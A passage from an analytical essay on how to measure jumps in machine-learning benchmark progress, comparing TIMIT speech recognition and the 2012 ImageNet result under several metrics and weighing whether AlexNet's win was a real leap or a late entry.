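The score in years divides the new gain by the earlier rate of progress, so it depends as much on how slow earlier progress was as on how large the gain is. When the curves are read yearly, a gain of 1.4 points on TIMIT scores higher than one of 9.4 points on ImageNet, because the earlier rate was 20 times higher on ImageNet. If the trend started in 1998, TIMIT's earlier rate would be zero and its jump infinite.

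The size of a jump in years is also very uncertain when the earlier trend is weak. The fall of 1.7 points between 1994 and 1998 has a standard error of about 0.7, if the two scores are independent. Varying that fall by two standard errors either way, with the new gain held fixed, puts the jump anywhere from about 5 years to more than 60. ImageNet scores have less sampling error, but their earlier trend is based on only one interval. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the 2012 jump would have been 7.8 years on the raw scale.

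The yearly reading seems fairer for TIMIT, because several groups published results during the standstill and failed to beat 24.4%, which is evidence that progress had slowed. Subtracting the whole standstill would make sense if progress had been due and merely arrived late. Still, a jump of about ten years is not remarkable. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 38 trends, though it had picked trends that it suspected of containing jumps, and it judged only 20 of the 88 to be clear departures from a well-established trend.

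### One result, seven sizes

The next table keeps the raw scale and changes only which results count.

| New result in 2009 | Compared with | Gain in points | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network, 23.0% | Record, new records only | 1.4 | −7.7 |
| Deep belief network, 23.0% | Record, read yearly | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| The same, about 21.8% with silences scored | Record, read yearly | 2.6 | 20 |
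| IBM's engineered system with speaker adaptation, 20.0% | Record, read yearly | 4.4 | 35 |
| Deep belief network, 23.0% | Neural results of 1994 and 2008 | 1.6 | 14 |
| The same, about 21.8% | Neural results of 1994 and 2008 | 2.8 | 25 |
| The same, about 21.8% | Neural results, with the Brno networks added | 0.2 | −1.5 |

The largest jump on the record curve came in 2009, from an engineered system that used speaker adaptation and discriminative training. Anyone who looked only at the record would conclude that these methods were the main advance that year.

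On the neural curve, AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of 14 or 25 years even when the record isn't read yearly, because the long short-term memory network of 2008 provides a recent earlier result. A list of records would omit that network because it set no record. The last row adds the Brno networks of 2006 and 2007, with one point added to their error rates because their test set was easier. The formula then gives −1.5 years, so the jump disappears. The Brno group also used its own set of phones, so the true figure could be well above −1.5 years, and whether the neural curve jumps in 2009 depends on this one doubtful comparison.

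A jump may also be the start of a change in the rate of progress, which Grace remarks is often the more basic event. According to AI Impacts, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The curve for neural networks on TIMIT looks similar.

### Counting records instead of years

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, compared each improvement with earlier improvements, without considering their dates. They had noticed that in speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible, each new record tends to be a smaller improvement than the one before. The typical size of an improvement falls as a power of the number of records so far.

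They then collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. To put these on one scale, they converted each error rate p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Their model for the size Δ of the nth improvement on a benchmark is

ln Δ = α + β ln n + ε,

where α varies between benchmarks and ε is random. The fit gave an average α of −1.545 and a β of −0.573, so a typical first improvement is 0.21 units and a typical second one 0.14. The random part is large. An improvement three times as big as the typical one, or a third as big, is nothing unusual.

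The second improvement on ImageNet, from 25.8% to 16.4%, is 0.57 units, four times the typical size. The fitted model would produce an improvement at least that large roughly one time in ten. The corresponding improvement on TIMIT, from 24.4% to 23.0%, is 0.08 units, about half the typical size. The model would produce one at least that large about two times in three.

This reverses the ranking by years. The 11-year wait before the TIMIT record inflates its score in years but is not a factor in Erdil and Sevilla's model. Both measures are valid. Years show how early a result came, and the size of successive improvements shows how unusual it was. If a history reports only one measure, that choice can determine which benchmark looks more dramatic.

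Erdil and Sevilla estimate that at most about one in fifty improvements is ten times larger than those of the recent past. But even the benchmark with the most improvements had only 13, too few to tell a power law from an exponential decline.

### Test conditions, failures and wrong labels

Comparing results from different test sets can easily produce a false jump. Lopes and Perdigão's survey gives core-set scores for only seven of the 18 systems in its table of TIMIT milestones. One of the seven, a 2009 system by Hifny and Renals, had an error rate of 26.6% on the core set and 23.0% on the complete test set plus the two sentences that every speaker read. The deep belief network also had an error rate of 23.0%, but on the core set. The 3.6-point difference between the 2009 system's two results is more than twice the gain under study.

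Omissions and dates also affect the measured jump. The survey leaves out the deep belief network's 23.0% error rate, so the first core-set result below 24.4% in its table is 22.7%, from 2010. Someone who relied on the survey would find a jump of 14 years in 2010 instead of one of 10.5 years in 2009.

Unpublished failures are harder to correct for, because without them we can't tell how much of a record's lead is luck. Suppose researchers ran 100 systems on the TIMIT core set, all with a true error rate of 24.4%. If the systems' errors were unrelated, the luckiest would have a measured error rate of about 23.1%, which would look like most of the 2009 gain. In practice, systems fail on many of the same phones. If any two shared 80% of their errors, the luckiest would measure about 23.7%. The size of the correction depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows because failed attempts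 are rarely published.

Erdil and Sevilla show that if every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution, the total number of attempts would have to grow about 2.7-fold for each new record. Researchers set five new records on MNIST between 2003 and 2012. For luck alone to explain them, the total number of attempts by 2012 would have to be about 2.7⁵, or nearly 150, times the total by 2003. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall in error, though it could explain any one record.

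Reusing a test set is a more persistent form of the same problem, though results on the recovered MNIST digits suggest that it did little to distort the ranking of methods there. TIMIT has no similar set of new test data to replace its core set, which has only 24 speakers, so a design could become tuned to those voices.

Wrong labels make progress near the end of a curve look smaller than it is. Suppose 0.5% of test labels are wrong and a system is always marked wrong on those cases. If its real error rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, its measured error rate falls from 1.5% to 1.0%, only a third. This distorts the logarithm and the reciprocal most, because they are the most sensitive to small error rates. Subtracting the label errors first would solve this, but only if someone has counted them.

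### Researchers who stop at the record

Record curves may also be smooth because researchers often tune a new method only until it beats the record, then publish it. The post *researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues this using the example of batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer of a network to a standard average and spread over a small batch of examples. The post calls it a relatively large advance and says that removing it from current networks would do great harm even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

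If this is common, record curves understate large advances, because the first result with a new method barely beats the old record and the rest of the improvement comes over several later papers. The MNIST records from 2006 to 2012 fit this account, since each made only four fewer errors than the last, but the steps would be small anyway on a test so close to its limit.

Commenters raised several objections:

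- ImageNet was nearly exhausted. At error rates of a few percent, part of what remains is wrong labels, and the important progress was taking place on other tasks.
- Incentives add points to a curve but do not prevent jumps. The post itself grants that networks with residual connections beat the record by a large margin.
- The first innovations in a technology tend to cause bigger jumps than later ones, whatever the incentives. Early planes improved abruptly, while today's airliners improve a little each year.
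- The same pressure to make tiny improvements will probably persist in future AI research, so smooth benchmarks may be a fair guide to it. The post had warned against generalising from them. In reply to this objection, another comment says that simple, powerful discoveries might still come late, because researchers may not search the possibilities efficiently.

The example is also weaker than it looks because current networks were designed around batch normalisation. The damage from removing it now is little evidence of how much it could have added when it was new. Rerunning the original comparison, with equal effort spent on tuning both versions, would give better evidence.

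Teams have less reason to stop improving their systems in contests with hidden answers, such as the traffic-sign final of 2011, because they can't see their rivals' scores. A small gain in an ordinary paper may therefore come from as large an advance as a big gain in such a contest.

### Result archives and common scales

Collecting results by hand takes a long time. Erdil and Sevilla took theirs from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their programs and kept tables of the best scores. Its owner, Meta, closed it without notice on 24 and 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by CodeSOTA, which offers a replacement. The site had 9,327 leaderboards. Coursera reports that the site's address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular research, and that surviving copies of the data contain nothing added since July 2025.

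In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, says that its leaderboards now support several measures for one benchmark. That would suit TIMIT, where a table needs separate columns for the core set and the complete set, and for scores with and without silences. But the new site is meant to track the current state of the art, and for a history of the 1990s people would have to read old papers and check their test conditions.

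Even complete tables would leave each benchmark on its own scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way to combine them. It gives every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them so that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid. Take an easy benchmark with D = 0 and a hard one with D = 2, both with slopes of 1. A model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If another model has only taken the hard benchmark and scored 50%, its capability must be 2, and it should score 88% on the easy one. In this way a long curve can continue after one benchmark becomes too easy.

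The method needs models with scores on several benchmarks. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on three or fewer. Its oldest benchmark dates from 2016.

Before 2012 the necessary overlap between benchmarks hardly exists. Nobody tested the phone recognisers on reading digits or the digit networks on transcribing speech. If two groups of benchmarks have no system in common, one can add any constant to all the capabilities and difficulties in one group without changing a single predicted score, so the data cannot show whether the digit network of 2003 was ahead of the phone recogniser of 2009. The question may not even make sense, because researchers trained a new network for every early benchmark, whereas a modern language model is one trained system that can answer many kinds of test. The scale would have to rate designs and training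 methods instead of trained networks. IDSIA's convolutional networks might then count as one system, since the group used similar designs for digits, Chinese characters, toys, photographs and traffic signs, but few of their rivals would.

Even with modern data, sudden changes are hard to identify. In simulations of progress at a constant rate, the method wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. A curve with five or six points, like TIMIT's, would be even more prone to false alarms.

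Researchers could supply the missing overlap by rebuilding the main designs of 1990 to 2012, training each on the same dozen old datasets, and scoring them all under one set of rules. Most of this would take little time on modern computers, and the results would also fill the years in which nobody published a neural result. But they would show what each design could achieve when trained by someone who knows how later networks are trained, as with the rebuilt digit network of 1989. To recover the historical neural curve, the experimenters would have to limit themselves to the training methods and computing power of each year, and guess how much tuning a group at the time would have done.

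## ImageNet 2012 seen from the earlier results

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts equates this drop to three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, but warns that the shape of the trend is "entirely ambiguous" because there were only two earlier contests. Russakovsky and colleagues list the losing teams' scores, which help show the trend in more detail.

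| Year | Teams | Three best teams without a deep network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2%, 33.6%, 44.6% | none |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8%, 31.0%, 36.0% | none |
| 2012 | 6 | 26.2%, 27.0%, 27.1% | 16.4% |

In 2012 all five of the network's rivals used Fisher vectors. Like visual words, this method groups SIFT-like descriptions of small patches, but it also records how the patches differ from each group's average and spread. ImageNet (2012) describes Oxford's entry as using 1,024 groups and representing each photograph by two lists of about 135,000 numbers, which a linear support vector machine then classified.

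Engineered methods had also improved quickly just before 2012. Xerox's team came second in 2010 with an error rate of 33.6%, and a year later its researchers reported 25.7% on the same test photographs, a fall of 7.9 points. The record on that test fell by only 2.5 points, because the 2010 winner had a lower error rate than Xerox.

In 2012 this progress seemed to stop. A new training procedure improved the Xerox team's results on the validation photographs, which teams use for tuning, by about 2%, but the team's contest score was worse than the year before. The Amsterdam team's error rate fell by 8% on the validation photographs but by less than 5% in the contest. The organisers had replaced 90 categories, and the new ones may have been slightly harder. If so, the change made the network's improvement look smaller than it was.

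### The winning network

The Toronto network has 650,000 units and eight layers with weights. The program scales each photograph, crops it to 256 by 256 pixels and subtracts the average training image. Five convolutional layers follow, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, then two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each and an output layer for the 1,000 categories. The convolutional layers hold only about 2.3 million of the 60 million weights, yet removing any of the middle ones raises the single-guess error rate by about two percentage points.

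The network was too large for one graphics card with three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. They trained the network for 90 passes through the photographs, which took five to six days.

To limit overfitting, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network on random squares of 224 by 224 pixels cut from each photograph, half of them mirrored. By their count, this gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph. They also shifted the colours at random to imitate lighting changes. In testing, they averaged the network's answers for ten squares cut from the same photograph.

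For each training example, dropout switches off each unit in the first two ordinary layers with a probability of one half. Suppose four such units each send a signal of 1 to the next layer. In training, two are active on average, so the average total is 2. In testing, all four are active, so the program halves their outputs to keep the total at 2.

| Change | Fall in error, one guess | Fall in error, five guesses |
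|---|---|---|
| Dropout, in an earlier version | 6.2 points | |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Second card, with more filters | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Averaging ten squares | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Normalising each response by those of neighbouring filters | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Random colour shifts | over 1 point | |
| Overlapping pooling regions | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

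The figure for dropout comes from *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, a preprint that the Toronto group posted in July 2012.

On the 2010 test set, a single network had an error rate of 17.0% with five guesses, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier result, a reduction of 34%. With one guess, the rates were 37.5% and 45.7%, a reduction of only 18%. On an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, the network made 33% fewer errors with five guesses and 14% fewer with one. The relative lead was therefore about twice as large under the contest's five-guess rule as it would have been with one guess.

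### The case for a late entry

The argument that ImageNet only revealed earlier progress has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Convolutional networks had been improving for years on small images.
2. Nobody entered a competitive one in 2010 or 2011.
3. The 2012 network was a larger version of a known design.
4. So the jump shows when a network first took the test, and says little about how much networks improved that year.

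Krizhevsky and colleagues lean partly toward this view. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, they call ImageNet the essential missing ingredient, a dataset "finally large enough to show what neural networks could really do".

The entry lists support the claim that networks were absent. In ImageNet's published list for 2010, only one team, from Harbin, mentions a neural network, which it used only to shorten lists of designed features. That list gives the team's error rate as 98.8%, while five random guesses would give 99.5%. (Russakovsky and colleagues report 78.7% for the team and don't explain the difference.) A team from MIT included Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had helped to build the Netflix RBMs, but its entry combined designed features and had an error rate of 54.4%. The contest also made designed features easy to use, because ImageNet (2010) offered all teams a ready-made set, and at least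 two built their entries on it. There is less evidence for 2011, since only four teams took part and the organisers describe the methods of just two, but the organisers date the arrival of large deep networks to 2012.

Neural networks did improve on small images, but less steadily than they would have to for the argument to hold. On CIFAR-10, the best convolutional network's error rate fell only slightly between 2010 and 2011, to 19.5%. In 2012 it fell to about 11%, which Krizhevsky and colleagues report for a single network with four layers. Late entry can't explain this fall of over 40% in about a year, because researchers had been testing networks on CIFAR-10 all along.

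Whether the design was known depends on how closely one looks. IDSIA's traffic-sign network of 2011 is the natural comparison.

| | Traffic signs, 2011 | ImageNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Input in pixels | 48 × 48 | 224 × 224 |
| Categories | 43 | 1,000 |
| Training pictures | about 39,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 5 |
| Weights per network | 1.5 million | 60 million |
| Networks in the committee | 25 | 5 |
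| Dropout | no | yes |

The number of weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of pictures, so both networks have around 40 or 50 weights per training picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues call their arrangement of two graphics cards "somewhat similar" to IDSIA's columns, except that their two halves exchange data. They credit rectified linear units to a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton, and note that their normalisation resembles the one Jarrett and colleagues used on Caltech-101 in 2009. Training on altered images was older still. Dropout, which came from the same group, was the only major ingredient new in 2012.

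### The case for a leap

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would also require that a network entered in 2010 or 2011 would have done well. Those who see a real leap can reply that nobody had shown this. A design that recognizes signs in images of 48 by 48 pixels may fail on photographs with 22 times as many pixels and far more varied contents. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that convolutional networks had until then been "prohibitively expensive" to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images. But they claim only that their network was one of the largest so far, not that it was the first at that scale. Having a thousand categories was not new either, because IDSIA's networks had already learned to recognize 3,755 Chinese characters.

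A better argument for a leap is that an early version of the network did worse than the best engineered method. In the July preprint, a convolutional network without dropout had an error rate of 48.6% with one guess on the 2010 test set, compared with 45.7% for the engineered method. With dropout, the network's error rate was 42.4%. If the group had entered the version without dropout, the result would probably have looked like another disappointing one for neural networks.

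The table of separate changes gives a rough estimate of what a network without the newest parts could have done. If the effects simply add up, removing dropout and the second graphics card raises the final one-guess error from 37.5% to 45.4%, and removing normalisation and overlapping pooling as well raises it to 47.2%. The winner of the 2010 contest had a one-guess error of 47.1%, so such a network would have been about level with the best engineered systems of 2010 and 2011.

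Later contests give a second, independent estimate. Convolutional networks won with error rates of 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, which were 29% and 43% lower than the previous year's winning rates. If networks had improved at the same pace before 2012, one entered in 2011 would have had an error rate of 23% to 29%, a range that includes the actual winner's 25.8%. One entered in 2010 would have had 32% to 50% and lost.

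By both estimates, networks were absent from the contest for perhaps a year in which they were roughly level with their rivals, and most of the 9.4-point fall in error came from improvements in the networks over the following year. Their late entry therefore explains why the jump appeared suddenly in the contest's results, but it accounts for only a small part of its size.

Both estimates could understate how well a 2011 network would have done. Removing a part from a network tuned to use it tends to exaggerate that part's value, and a team without dropout could have chosen a smaller network that overfitted less. Progress after 2012 may also be a poor guide to progress before it, because 24 teams entered in 2013, most of them with convolutional networks. If progress was slower before the 2012 win, a 2011 network's error rate would have been closer to 16.4%, and late entry would explain more.

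### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The Computer History Museum in California released the original AlexNet source code in March 2025, after five years of negotiation with Google, which had bought the Toronto team's company. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the museum's curator Hsu (2025) describes how the network came about, drawing partly on correspondence with Hinton and Krizhevsky.

Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a program that trained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 on a graphics card. In 2011 his fellow student Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the program to several cards and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Over the next year he kept adjusting the settings and retraining until the network beat its competitors.

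CIFAR-10 remained useful for trying ideas with little computation. It was used to compare rectified linear units with the older S-shaped function, and to test normalisation, which lowered a small network's error rate from 13% to 11%. Work on the small benchmark thus contributed working code and tested parts, a more direct link to the 2012 result than a smooth curve of improving scores would be.

A year of tuning is consistent with the network improving a great deal between 2011 and the contest, and it means the 2012 score was not a first attempt. Krizhevsky and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives a one-guess error rate of 39.7% and 500,000 units, apparently for an earlier version than the one in the paper. Together with the preprint's two figures and the paper's own, this gives four neural network error rates on the same test set: 48.6%, 42.4%, 39.7% and 37.5%. Had the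 group published each version as it finished, the record would have fallen from 45.7% in three steps of 3.3, 2.7 and 2.2 points.

A group with the right program could probably have found the computing power for a serious attempt at ImageNet in 2011. The 2012 network trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, or 10 to 12 card-days. IDSIA's best digit network of 2010 had trained for 4.8 days on one card, so the ImageNet network took a little over twice as much card time, though on newer cards.

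### Predictions and doubts

Sutskever came closest to predicting the result. Hsu reports that Sutskever believed neural networks would perform better with more data, and saw ImageNet as the chance to show it. This forecast gave the direction of the result but not the ten-point margin. LeCun's complaint that Caltech-101 had too few labels also implied that convolutional networks should do better with more of them.

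Many vision researchers did not expect neural networks to do well. In the 2017 reprint of their ImageNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that around the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most researchers in the field thought a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand, based on an understanding of the task. This account comes from the contest's winners, and it omits a better reason for doubt, which was the networks' weak results on the ordinary photographs of Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10.

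Krizhevsky and colleagues could not assume that their audience knew the method, so their slides on the winning entry begin by explaining what a neuron is. According to Hsu, when Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence in October 2012, veteran vision researchers remained unconvinced, while LeCun called it a turning point. The researchers' doubt was harder to defend than doubt about a forecast, because they had already seen the result, which was measured on hidden test answers.

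### What the small benchmarks implied

A forecaster who had collected the earlier results could have asked how many errors networks made for every error of the best other method.

| Benchmark | Best other method | Convolutional network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 2009 | 15.7% | 34.5% | 2.20 |
| Traffic signs, January 2011 | 2.12% | 1.03% | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2011 | 18.50% | 19.51% | 1.05 |
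| CIFAR-10, 2012, single networks on unaltered contrast | 18.50% | 15.9% | 0.86 |
| Scanned Chinese characters, 2012 | 10.01% | 6.5% | 0.65 |
| ImageNet 2010 test set, one guess | 45.7% | 37.5% | 0.82 |
| ImageNet 2010 test set, five guesses | 25.7% | 17.0% | 0.66 |

At the end of 2011 the known ratios ran from 0.49 to 2.20, too wide a range to predict a winner. Differences in training set size explained some of the spread. ImageNet has about 1,200 labelled photographs per category, against 30 in Caltech-101 and roughly 900 in the traffic-sign contest, so there was good reason to give Caltech-101 little weight. The remaining results suggested a close race on photographs and a clear win for neural networks on printed or written symbols. I think a reasonable forecast at that point would have given a well-trained network roughly even odds of winning, with a wide margin possible but unlikely.

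By early 2012, IDSIA's new CIFAR-10 results had changed the outlook. Single networks had a ratio of 0.86, close to the 0.82 that the Toronto network later reached on ImageNet when allowed one guess per image. CIFAR-10 was the obvious benchmark to use because it also had ordinary photographs and thousands of labelled images per category. But its images were tiny, and the close match is partly luck. Averaging eight networks gave a ratio of 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so the forecast also depended on how many networks a team would train.

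From July 2012, people could judge neural networks by a result on ImageNet instead of extrapolating from small images. Three months before the talk in Florence, the dropout preprint reported an error rate of 42.4% on ImageNet's 2010 test set, 3.3 points lower than the best published engineered method.
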